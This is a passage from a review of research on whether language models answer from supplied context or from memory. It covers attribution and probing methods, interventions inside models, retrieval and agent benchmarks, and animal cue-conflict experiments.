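| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The lowest values are barely above what unrelated rankings would give. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a fault because they expect a passage that contributes to an answer to keep its rank whatever the model knows. But a measure of reliance should rank three of the six passages lower once the model has learned them, because they then matter less. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, as this account predicts, while those from TokenShapley, which uses internal representations, changed only slightly. However, some of the reordering may be noise, since ContextCite removes parts at random. Running each method twice on the same model would show how much.

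They also tested whether the top-ranked segments helped the base model (the model before fine-tuning) answer correctly. They measured the share of the context's benefit that remained when the model saw only those segments, and the share lost when those segments were removed. With ContextCite on Qwen3-32B, the top segment alone preserved 57% of the benefit, but removing it lost only 7%, so the other five segments could mostly replace it. The quality score is the geometric mean of the two shares, which here is 0.20. TracLLM had the best quality score in seven of nine comparisons but some of the lowest consistency. The attribution preservation score is the harmonic mean of quality and consistency, so it also penalizes a method whose ranking changes because the model has learned something.

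Source separation is the share of segments that a method correctly labels as known from fine-tuning or available only in the context. The four methods produce scores rather than labels, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to convert them. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a segment is labeled as context if it has at least a sixth of the total score, and as memory otherwise. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. The conversion rule probably doesn't explain these poor results, because no other cutoff beat chance on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

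The choice of questions may explain more, because the test included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the base model got wrong. The fine-tuned model needed none of the six segments, including the three it had never seen, so a perfect measure of reliance could score all six near zero and fail the test. The result shows that these scores can't identify where a passage's content was learned, but it doesn't show that they measure reliance badly.

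Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pre-training, the original training on a very large body of text. Trinh and colleagues chose it because the makers of public models rarely disclose their training data. But a model may store facts from brief fine-tuning on one subject differently from facts that appeared in many forms during pre-training. Trinh and colleagues used one fine-tuning method, LoRA, and recommend testing others. They also describe the questions and answers as coming from the training data, so the models may have learned some answers directly rather than from the passages. The passages left out of fine-tuning may still have been in the pre-training data.

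*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) avoids fine-tuning by comparing a model's internal activity on documents from its pre-training data with its activity on documents outside it. The comparison can show an average difference between the two groups, but not whether a particular answer came from context or memory, because a model may still read a document in its context even if it was trained on that document.

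### Probes that predict the source

Researchers have also looked for the source of an answer in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every word or word piece. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. A simple one calculates

p(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned from labeled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability.

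Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer came from the context or from memory. They gave four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters a false statement, such as that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, followed by the same sentence without its last word. They labeled the source as context if the model wrote "Japan", and as memory if it wrote the answer it had given without the false statement. They then tested the probes on types of fact the probes had not been trained on. The best success rate was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. At the first word of the prompt, before the false claim, the rate was about 50%, as expected.

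The most informative activations came from the words just before the answer. The answer also determined the label, so the probe may have detected which word the model was about to write rather than a separate record of where that word came from. Tighidet and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and note that it covers only cases where the context contradicted what the model already knew.

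Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on examples without contradictions. They took names from Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The resulting dataset, AttriWiki, has 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. The table gives results for a simple probe that combines activations from all layers at the first word or word piece of the answer.

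| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New AttriWiki examples | F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Questions that the model could answer only from the passage | 92% to 99.6% labeled context |
| Questions with no passage | 95.5% to 99.6% labeled memory |
| Known facts with an irrelevant passage | 92% labeled memory |
| The answer's words in an unrelated passage | Score of 0.72 |
| Known facts with a passage that also gives the answer | 87.1% labeled context |

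Using the last part of the name instead raised F1 to as much as 0.96 with a more complex probe. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so wording accounts for some of the success. The more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, almost chance, when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage, apparently because the probe had learned to detect repeated words.

In AttriWiki, the memory examples are all facts the model could already recall, and the context examples are all facts it couldn't. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether a fact is familiar. The last row of the table is evidence against this, because those facts are familiar and the probe still usually labels them as context. But no one knows the correct label for those cases. The model had already answered the same questions without the passage, so a removal test would show little reliance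 on the passage. The probe estimates whether the model's activity resembles its activity when the answer is available only from the passage, which is different from whether the model needed the passage.

Trinh and colleagues claim that such classifiers fail when the context overlaps with the training data, but they didn't test any. The probe gives some useful warning of errors. When a question required memory and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to context were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong.

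### Changing the source from inside

To show that the model uses a signal that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

Early attempts focused on attention heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identifies context heads, which promote the answer in the supplied text, and memory heads, which promote the learned one. It uses each head's output on an altered prompt to calculate how much the head matters for each answer. Disabling either kind of head moves the model toward the other source, which shows that the heads affect the choice in the cases tested.

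A head identified as a context head on one task may not have the same role on another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested heads on passages with only the answer replaced and on passages rewritten to be coherent, the same difference that changed the results of conflict tests on whole models. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the earlier paper found that a small change in how strongly the passage conflicts with memory can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse, and that the effects of several interventions don't necessarily add up.

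In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) intervened on the stored results of the model's earlier processing. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores keys and values for each word. When the model processes later words, attention uses the keys to find earlier words and the values to retrieve information from them. The researchers gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a document and a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is. The models had to answer and then say whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. When the document stated that the capital is Paris, the models answered Paris and attributed the answer to the document. When the document was irrelevant, they gave the same answer but attributed it to their own knowledge.

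Replacing or removing the stored document after the models answered never changed their reports. But when the researchers copied the stored keys and values for the question and answer from one run into another with identical question and answer text, every report matched the run that the keys and values came from. The models must therefore have based their reports on something stored while answering, not on rereading the document.

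The researchers then calculated the average difference d between the stored values in runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, and added or subtracted it:

V′ = V ± αd

Here V is a stored value and α sets the strength of the change. Applied after the answer at a strength of 3, the change reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports on the two smaller models, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applied during the answer at a strength of 2, it also changed which source supplied the answer. When the document contradicted the model's knowledge and the prompt included an instruction to favor the document, pushing toward memory switched 71% of answers on OLMo-3-7B and 51% on Qwen3-8B. When the instruction was to favor memory, pushing toward the document switched 85% and 73%, respectively.

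This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the signal affected both the report and the answer. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the signal represents the available evidence, the evidence the model used, or both. A supporting document about Paris doesn't separate these possibilities, since the model also learned the capital in training. The researchers kept only runs whose initial report was the expected one, so the study doesn't show that such reports are reliable in general.

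### Unusually large values in attention

These experiments vary the source of a single fact. Another way to look for separate mechanisms is to damage one part of a model and compare the effect on different tasks. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) did this with unusually large values in the queries and keys, the lists of numbers that an attention head compares to determine how much weight each earlier word gets. These values occur at a few positions in the lists, and the researchers define them as more than five times the head's average. This pattern appears in many models that use RoPE, a common method of encoding word order, but not in the models without RoPE that they examined.

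Jin and colleagues replaced the largest values with an average while the model read the prompt, but not while it wrote the answer. The table shows accuracy before and after this change. GSM8K is a set of math word problems. In the number task, the model has to find a six-digit number hidden in irrelevant text, and in IMDB it has to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The other tasks are yes/no questions about facts.

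| Model | GSM8K | Hidden number | IMDB | Cities | Sports | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 100 → 2.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 91.0 → 73.5 | 84.0 → 68.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 100 → 9.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 93.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 100 → 9.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

The damage was much greater on tasks that depend on the supplied text. Replacing the smallest values instead changed almost nothing. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values are critical for understanding context and matter much less for recalling facts.

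Part of the difference comes from the tests. Guessing scores 50% on a yes/no question and close to zero on a hidden number. Llama3-8B's score on art questions fell from 43.5 points above chance to 14, a loss of about two-thirds, compared with about a third when calculated from the raw scores. The raw IMDB scores may instead exaggerate the loss. A model that could no longer understand a review but still answered "positive" or "negative" should score about 50%. These models scored between 1.8% and 11%, probably because they had stopped giving usable answers. Llama3-8B's output on this task also became very repetitive.

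The control also has a weakness, because replacing the smallest numbers probably disturbs the model less than replacing the largest, whatever role the numbers play. A better control would change other numbers by the same total amount.

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that used the same kind of question throughout. They added a false claim to the city questions, for instance that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and asked whether it was still in the United States. Two undamaged models scored about 50%. They scored higher with the large values replaced, as one would expect if the damage made them less able to use the false claim. This supports the conclusion better than the table does, because a general loss of ability should not raise accuracy. The intervention shows that the large values help the model use its context, but recall also got worse, so it doesn't show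 that recall works without them.

The finding matters for compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. GPTQ, a compression method that doesn't protect the large values, reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy on two sets of math problems to about 75% of its original level but left recall of facts nearly unchanged. A tester who checks a compressed model only on factual recall could miss the drop in math accuracy.

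### The same comparison in other architectures

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) used the same division of tasks to study how models learn from examples in the prompt. It compared transformers with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word, and with hybrids of the two. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The study used 17 recall tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and 16 tasks that required understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech.

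The researchers looked for heads whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. They averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled examples, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then added the outputs of the heads that raised it most to prompts with no examples. In a separate test, they replaced those heads' outputs with an average across tasks.

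On recall tasks, adding the outputs improved performance in most models. On passage tasks, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse. In every model except Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model, the best heads for recall tasks were mostly different from the best heads for passage tasks. Disabling heads hurt Mamba2-1.3B about as much as it hurt the other models, but adding the outputs helped it little, even on recall tasks, so models with similar scores can work differently internally.

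These interventions show that the heads help with recall tasks. They are weaker evidence that the model uses context through a separate mechanism, because the researchers studied only one mechanism and found that it explained little on the passage tasks. The low overlap between the best heads is also hard to interpret, because the ranking on passage tasks was less concentrated and might overlap little even with a second ranking from the same kind of task. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, since the recall group includes capitalizing a word, which requires no stored fact, and the passage group has noisier labels.

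### Running every item without context first

None of these methods can yet determine the source of an arbitrary answer, but a tester can check beforehand which answers the model can give without the context. Brink and colleagues did this for each name in AttriWiki. They also asked a set of reading questions without the paragraphs, to analyze known and unknown items separately.

The separation matters because average reliance combines two quantities:

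R = k × R(known) + (1 − k) × R(unknown)

Here k is the share of items the model can answer without the context. Suppose a tester has 200 true pages and measures how much each page raises accuracy on two tasks.

| Task | Known without the page | R, known items | R, unknown items | R, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 120 of 200 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Complete a sentence | 60 of 200 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

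Average reliance is much higher on the second task, but the model uses the pages equally well on both. The difference comes entirely from how many facts it can recall under each prompt. The tester should therefore run the no-context check with each task's own wording and compare items that have the same result in that check on both tasks. Otherwise the comparison would involve different facts, and familiar facts can be harder for a document to override.

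Known and unknown items also need different tests. For unknown items, removing the page measures how much the model relies on it. For known items, removing the page will usually change the answers very little, so the tester should change the fact on the page and count how often the model's answer changes to match. The model can't summarize an article without seeing it, but the tester can ask about each fact in the summary separately.

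A single correct answer may be a guess, so each item needs several wordings. Three wordings for 200 items on two tasks would take 1,200 short calls. The tester should measure the no-context score in separate runs, because the items sorted as known are the ones the model answered well in the sorting runs.

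## From constructed passages to retrieved documents

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote or edited the passages to fit the test. Even the RAG task that Sun and colleagues used supplied exactly one passage for each answer. A real search may return documents that are long, vague or irrelevant. Studies that compare the two suggest that a model's reliance on constructed passages does not reliably predict its reliance on retrieved ones, because both the size and the direction of the effect can change.

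### What a search returns

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built DRUID, a test set based on 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. For each claim they took the fact-checker's own summary and up to four other snippets. They found the other snippets by collecting the top 20 results from both Google and Bing, splitting the pages into paragraphs and keeping those that a ranking model placed highest. Two paid annotators then judged whether each snippet was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.50 for claims from one fact-checking site.

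They compared DRUID's 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence with two constructed sets. CounterFact consists of short template sentences, such as one giving Thomas Ong's citizenship as Pakistan instead of Singapore. ConflictQA comes from Xie and colleagues' experiments, in which ChatGPT wrote passages supporting false answers. Every passage in both sets gives a definite answer. About half of the retrieved snippets in DRUID did not, because they took no clear position or lacked the necessary information. A model may be right to keep its answer after reading such a snippet, but a conflict test cannot score that as correct.

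Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID. Llama 3.1 8B's answer without evidence contradicted 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, compared with 58% of the supporting snippets in DRUID. Because most supporting snippets in DRUID conflicted with the model's answer, Hagström and colleagues' description of such conflicts as rare in retrieved text is too strong for those snippets. The share across all retrieved text must be much lower, though, because a snippet with no clear position can't conflict with anything.

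### Scoring the effect of evidence

To score how much a snippet changed a model's verdict, they asked the model to judge each claim as True, False or None, first without the evidence and then with it. For each of the three verdicts, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

Δ = (P_with − P_without) / (1 − P_without) if the probability rose

Δ = (P_with − P_without) / P_without if it fell

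The accumulated context usage (ACU) averages the three changes and counts each one as positive if it goes the way the evidence points. For refuting evidence,

ACU = [Δ(False) − Δ(True) − Δ(None)] / 3

Suppose a refuting snippet raises the probability of False from 0.2 to 0.6, and lowers True from 0.5 to 0.25 and None from 0.3 to 0.15. Each probability has moved half as far as it could, so the ACU is 0.5. A score of 1 means the evidence fully determined the verdict, and a negative score means the probabilities shifted away from the verdict the evidence supports.

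ACU measures reliance, but it scales the difference, so a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 counts as much as one from 0.2 to 0.6. Evidence that only confirms what a model already accepts can therefore score high. A tester who wants to know how many answers would change should also report the unscaled difference.

On the two constructed sets, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B relied much more on supporting evidence than on refuting evidence, which often had negative scores. With DRUID, negative scores were rare, supporting evidence had less effect than in the constructed sets, and refuting evidence had more. Hagström and colleagues' summary that synthetic data inflates context use therefore fits only the supporting evidence. The constructed refuting passages made the models look less responsive than they were to real documents, so a tester couldn't correct for constructed text by lowering every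 score by the same amount.

The way researchers built the sets may explain much of the difference. A supporting passage in CounterFact repeats the claim, so a model could answer True by matching the words. Llama 2 7B generated the claims in ConflictQA, and the supporting passages agree with what that model had learned. The answer format is a less likely cause, because Hagström and colleagues converted all the constructed questions into claims to verify. They also report that the conversion left the models' internal mechanism for CounterFact unchanged. It is still unknown whether the DRUID results would hold for ordinary question answering, and tests on two small models can't establish how current systems behave.

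### Properties that stopped predicting reliance

Earlier studies had explained a model's reliance on a passage by single properties of that passage, such as its similarity to the question. Hagström and colleagues tested these explanations by correlating each property with ACU, separately for supporting and refuting evidence.

| Property of the evidence | Constructed sets | DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Shares words with the claim | The strongest predictor for supporting passages in ConflictQA | Weak |
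| Refers to an outside source | Weak in ConflictQA | Weak |
| Is long | Llama relied less on long refuting passages in ConflictQA, but not in CounterFact | Llama relied less on long refuting snippets |
| Comes from a fact-checking site | Not applicable | Both models relied more on refuting snippets |

Word overlap is the clearest example of a finding that did not carry over from constructed passages to retrieved documents. With constructed passages, models favored text that resembled the question. A developer relying on that result might rewrite real documents to match likely queries and gain little.

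The origin of a snippet predicted reliance better than most features of its text. Fact-checking articles tend to address the claim directly, use assertive language and give several arguments, and Hagström and colleagues suspect that the combination matters more than any one feature. These articles may also state the verdict outright, which makes the task easier. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a property has no effect, because many properties vary together in real documents and the influence of one can cancel or hide that of another. Testing whether assertive wording matters would require changing only the wording of a retrieved snippet.

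### Seven techniques on three datasets

If models rely differently on constructed and retrieved text, methods for changing that reliance may also work differently on each. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such methods on nine models, from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A. The tests used CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions (NQ), whose contexts come from Wikipedia. Each context was relevant and consistent with the correct answer, relevant but conflicting, or irrelevant.

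Their main score gives 1 point when the model's answer matches a relevant context, even a false one. When the context is irrelevant, the model gets the point for repeating the answer it gave without context. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models on which they could run all seven techniques.

| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting | NQ, conflicting | DRUID, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, irrelevant |
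|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 65.0 | 57.1 | 84.5 | 31.0 |
| Choosing the best of 12 prompts | 98.6 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 35.3 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 52.7 | 13.2 | 81.0 | 48.1 |
| Disabling memory heads | 84.0 | 64.4 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 26.9 |
| Disabling context heads | 27.6 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 9.1 | 60.1 | 56.5 | 90.6 | 40.8 |
| ACD | 11.5 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 96.9 | 44.6 |
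| Separate checking steps | 11.6 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 100.0 | 73.3 |

The head-disabling methods come from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. COIECD and ACD combine the word probabilities the model computes with the context and without it. COIECD is designed to favor a conflicting context, and ACD to limit the influence of an irrelevant one. The checking steps have the model judge whether the context is relevant, then whether its own answer is faithful to the context, and revise the answer if necessary.

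A better prompt raised this model's score on conflicting CounterFact contexts by 73 points, but by less than 2 on NQ and not at all on DRUID. Other models showed the same pattern. On CounterFact, prompting raised the scores of seven of the nine models to between 94.2 and 100. On NQ, only Qwen2.5-1.5B's score changed by more than 2.5 points, and on DRUID the changes ranged from a loss of 9.8 points to a gain of 7.1.

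The default prompts probably account for much of this. The NQ and DRUID defaults already contained instructions and worked examples, whereas the CounterFact default contained only the sentence to complete. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques may help only when the original prompt is poor. The CounterFact gain therefore shows how strongly an instruction can affect the use of a supplied sentence, but it is weak evidence of how much a well-written prompt could still be improved. The instruction also lowered the model's score on irrelevant CounterFact contexts from 84.5 to 35.3, apparently because it led the model to follow whatever text was supplied.

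On conflicting CounterFact contexts, fine-tuning took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only to 62.3 and the 32-billion-parameter version from 4.9 to 18.0. These results don't support the paper's own statement that fine-tuning, prompting and disabling memory heads bring every model to a perfect score.

The largest DRUID gain in the table is also misleading. Disabling context heads raised the score on conflicting contexts from 57.1 to 81.4 but lowered the score on consistent ones from 87.8 to 3.1. Many of DRUID's "conflicting" contexts are snippets with too little information, for which the expected answer is None. The model matched the fact-checkers' verdicts on only 2.7% of all items, so it was most likely answering None nearly every time. A tester who looked only at conflicting contexts would mistake this for better use of evidence.

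No technique worked well on every type of context. The checking steps more than doubled the NQ score on irrelevant contexts but lowered it by about 10 points on consistent contexts and 13 on conflicting ones. When judging relevance, models sometimes dismissed a passage as irrelevant because it contradicted what they had learned in training, despite instructions to set that knowledge aside.

Hagström and colleagues could barely test irrelevant contexts on DRUID, because only about 17 test items (0.4%) have them. On NQ, some contexts labeled irrelevant may be relevant, since in 244 cases (14%) at least five of the nine models switched to the correct answer when given the context.

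### Training with and without supplied text

A developer can also change the balance during instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three base models on 29,000 examples. One version was trained with relevant passages placed next to the sentences they supported, and the other with no passages. They then tested both versions on 11 sets of questions with context supplied. One of these sets, NQ Conflict, contains passages that contradict the usual answer.

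| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without passages | All 11 sets, trained with passages | NQ Conflict, trained without passages | NQ Conflict, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The average gain was 5.5 points across the 11 question sets and 15 points on NQ Conflict. But Llama 2's score fell by almost 10 points on T-REx, a set of simple facts, and Qwen2.5's fell by about 6 on HotpotQA. So even training meant to strengthen the use of context in general can help on one question set and hurt on another.

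When Llama 3.1 wrote answers to NQ questions, the version trained with passages gave its highest attention to the context for 60.6% of the words and word pieces, compared with 23.6% for the other version. Attention alone doesn't show reliance, but the similarity between each version's internal activity with and without the context is better evidence. The average similarity was 0.55 for the version trained with passages and 0.83 for the other, so the context changed the first version's processing more.

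The versions trained with passages did worse than the others when tested without context. Lee and colleagues show this difference in a chart but don't state its size. They propose that these models had learned to look for answers in the text and had stored less in their parameters. To test this, they trained further versions on false facts. The version trained with passages memorized fewer of the false facts and kept more of its original knowledge than the version trained without passages. The poorer recall may therefore come mostly from learning less during tuning rather than from losing older knowledge.

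A comparison of training objectives supports this account. In the main experiment, the models learned to predict only the response. When Lee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 to predict the passages, its average score with context fell from 61.5 to 55.9, below that of the version trained with no passages. Its recall without context was as good or better. Training a model to reproduce a passage favors storing the content more than training it only to use the passage does.

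Mixing equal numbers of examples with and without passages gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models and choosing between them by whether a request included context scored slightly higher on average (56.7 compared with 55.6). But Lee and colleagues supplied relevant text in most of their tests, whereas a search may return nothing useful. Because this way of choosing depends only on whether context is present, the question would still go to the model that recalls less.

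The training also affected how models used images. Lee and colleagues used each version as the language part of a model that describes pictures, and the version trained on passages scored 8.8 points higher on a test of image descriptions. When they told the grader to penalize invented details heavily, the difference grew to 18.1 points. The models were the same both times, so the size of the improvement depended a great deal on the grading instructions.

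### How much text the search returns

Adding documents can weaken these effects. The advantage of training with passages shrank as Lee and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages toward 20, perhaps because a model that relies more on its context is also easier to distract.

Tao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that responses were about 70% contextual and 30% parametric, but this split also varied with the amount of text supplied and the model, so it isn't a fixed property of language models. Across nine models, the contextual share averaged 56% with 10 sentences, 64% with 20, and 67% with 30 or more. Claude 3 Opus went from 48% with 10 sentences to 73% with 30, while GPT-4o stayed between 67% and 69% throughout. The small model Phi-3 reached only 49% with 50 sentences.

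When given 25 or more sentences, GPT-4o drew mainly on the first quarter. This could be because the order of search results matters, or because an encyclopedia article tends to put its most important facts at the beginning. Shuffling the sentences would separate the two explanations. In the shorter contexts of *CUB*, the position of the answer had little correlation with whether models used it.

### Agents whose information changes

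An agent is a model that completes a task in several steps by operating software. Its context may include standing instructions, a user's request, later corrections, web pages and images, some of which change while it works. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop, find tutorials or save places on simulated websites for a user who wears a camera. In one task, the user asks for the tortillas they are cooking with, and the agent has to identify the product from the video.

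Six models attempted the same 200 tasks in three forms. Their average success rate was 86.1% when a text request stated everything the agent needed, 64.2% when the agent had to work from the original requests and a complete recording, and 63.4% when the video arrived during the task. The websites and goals were the same, so success depended heavily on where the information came from. But the text had already resolved any ambiguity, so part of the gap reflects the extra work of interpreting the scene.

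In 30 of the tasks, the request stayed the same but the scene changed. The change made a choice based on the earlier scene wrong in half of these ("replace" tasks) and left it right in the other half ("retain" tasks). Chen and colleagues ran each task with no alert about the change, with an alert, and with an alert plus a description of the new scene. The table gives the number of successes out of 15, calculated from the published rates and differences.

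| Model | Replace, no alert | Replace, alert | Replace, alert and description | Retain, no alert | Retain, alert | Retain, alert and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

For DeepSeek, the alert lowered success on replace tasks by 20 points (95% interval −40 to 0) and raised it on retain tasks by 33 points (95% interval 13 to 60). Averaging the two gives a gain of 7 points, which hides the loss on replace tasks. Adding the description moved both results in the opposite direction. In one retain task, the description mentioned that the user had put down a blue-and-white shirt and picked up a red-and-black one. DeepSeek then chose the red-and-black shirt, although the user had asked about the blue-and-white one.

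This looks like task dependence, since the same kind of cue helped on one task and hurt on another, but the evidence is thin. The differences amount to three and five tasks, and the alert had the opposite effects on Kimi. Chen and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and their intervals reflect differences between recordings, not between repeated runs. In another comparison, they ran 92 task versions three times each, and DeepSeek succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 24 of them.

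The agent had not made a correct choice before the scene changed in any of the 135 retain runs, so the retain tasks also didn't test whether it would keep a correct choice, despite their name. DeepSeek's gain came from choosing correctly after the change.

### System prompts, messages and tool outputs

None of these comparisons changed the agent's standing instructions or the content of the web pages, so they don't show how much agents rely on either.

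A test could put the same kind of fact in several sources. Suppose an office assistant's system prompt, the user's message and a calendar tool each give the number of people at a meeting as either 10 or 12, which makes eight combinations. For each source, the tester would switch its number between 10 and 12 while keeping the other two fixed, and count how often the assistant's answer changes to match. The tester would repeat this for all four settings of the other two sources, because two sources that agree can hide the influence of the third. The assistant would do two tasks with the same meetings, booking a room and writing an invitation. If the calendar influences the booking more than the invitation, the assistant's reliance on the tool depends on the task.

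Success rates can't replace such a test, because an agent can use a source and still fail. In 98 of the tasks in *EgoUseBench*, the user changed the request. DeepSeek succeeded on 73.5% of them when the change came while the agent was working, and on 53.1% when it came after the agent had finished. In 20 of the 26 tasks where only the late change led to failure, the agent found everything the new request called for but left something from the old request in the cart or playlist.

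An agent can also succeed without using a source. In 28 other tasks, the request could refer to more than one object, and the agent could ask the user which one they meant. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs by four models. In 69, the agent picked the right object while the request still had at least two possible readings. The agent asked the user and got an answer before choosing in only 3 runs.

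## Cue-conflict tests on animals and on multimodal models

A successful run doesn't show which source an agent used, and researchers who study animals have the same problem. A pigeon that finds food may have used color, place or sound. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of minds across species, have therefore developed tests that present cues separately or in conflict. One series of these experiments is an early and well-controlled example of task dependence, in which the same two cues controlled behavior differently depending on what followed them.

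### Light for food, sound for shock

Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations"*, trace this research to a 1966 experiment by Garcia and Koelling. Rats drank flavored water while a light and a noise were on. Some then became sick from X-rays or a drug, and others received an electric shock. The researchers later presented the cues separately and found that the sick rats had associated sickness with the flavor, while the shocked rats had associated shock with the light and noise.

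In 1973, Foree and LoLordo found a similar split between sight and hearing. They trained hungry pigeons to press a treadle during a five-second signal that always combined a tone with a red light, so the pigeons could have learned the task from either cue. Pressing produced grain for one group and prevented a shock for the other. The researchers then presented each cue alone and counted the presses. The pigeons trained with food pressed often during the light and seldom during the tone, while those trained with shock pressed more during the tone than during the light.

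Later experiments of this kind report the result as a share:

share for the light = 100 × L / (L + T)

L is the number of responses during the light and T the number during the tone. An animal that presses 30 times during the light and 10 times during the tone scores 75%, and a score of 50% means the two cues have equal control. The test is a form of ablation because presenting the light alone amounts to removing the tone. It measures each cue's effect by itself, and the cue with the stronger effect may not be the one the animal follows when the two conflict.

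In *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo (1980) removed the treadle, so food or shock followed the signal whatever the pigeons did. The red light made the food group peck, and the tone made the shock group raise their heads and prance. The researchers trained four more groups with only one cue each. Pigeons responded to the light alone when it signaled food but not shock, and to the tone alone when it signaled shock but not food. The difference therefore doesn't depend on the two cues competing for attention during training. Neither cue had an effect in control groups, for which the signals did not predict food or shock.

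Pecking and prancing are different responses, and pecking may suit a light better than a tone because a bird needs something to peck at. Foree and LoLordo's experiment avoids this problem because both groups made the same movement on a treadle. In 1982, Schindler and Weiss found the same pattern in rats that pressed a lever.

### What the food and shock tasks had confounded

Weiss and Panlilio propose that animals attend to the light when the signal makes their situation relatively attractive and to the tone when the signal makes it relatively aversive, whatever the reward. The signal marked the better part of the session for pigeons working for grain, which they got only while it was on, and the worse part for pigeons avoiding shock, which were safe while it was off.

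With Schindler, they had tested this in 1993 by creating both situations with food alone and then with shock alone.

| Group of rats | While the tone and light were on | While both were off | Share for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, signal attractive | Pressing earned food | No food | 65.0% |
| Food, signal unattractive | Pressing turned the signal off | Food for not pressing | 39.6% |
| Shock, signal attractive | Pressing postponed shock | Unavoidable shocks, and a shock for pressing | Nearly all |
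| Shock, signal aversive | Pressing postponed shock | No shocks | Just over 20% |

The two food groups spent about half of each session with the signal on and pressed at similar rates, 13.9 and 12.9 times a minute, so differences in activity don't explain the result. Each group had only five rats, but the lowest share in the first group (47.6%) was above the highest in the second (44.0%). If the groups did not differ, a separation this complete would occur by chance in only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten rats into two groups of five. The first group's preference for the light is less certain than the difference between the groups, because three of its five rats scored between 47.6% and 57.5% and the other two raised the average to 65%.

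The shock groups provide the best evidence. While the signal was on, both groups were under the same rule and received shocks at the same rate. They differed only in the conditions when the signal was off, yet the controlling cue changed from the tone to the light. Panlilio and Weiss obtained much the same result with pigeons in 2005.

The account has weaknesses. The rats' lever presses showed that they would work to end the unattractive food signal, but the claim that rats preferred the attractive shock signal rests mainly on other studies, in which animals favored shocks they could predict and avoid. Weiss and Panlilio are also reviewing their own experiments, and they call any evolutionary explanation speculative.

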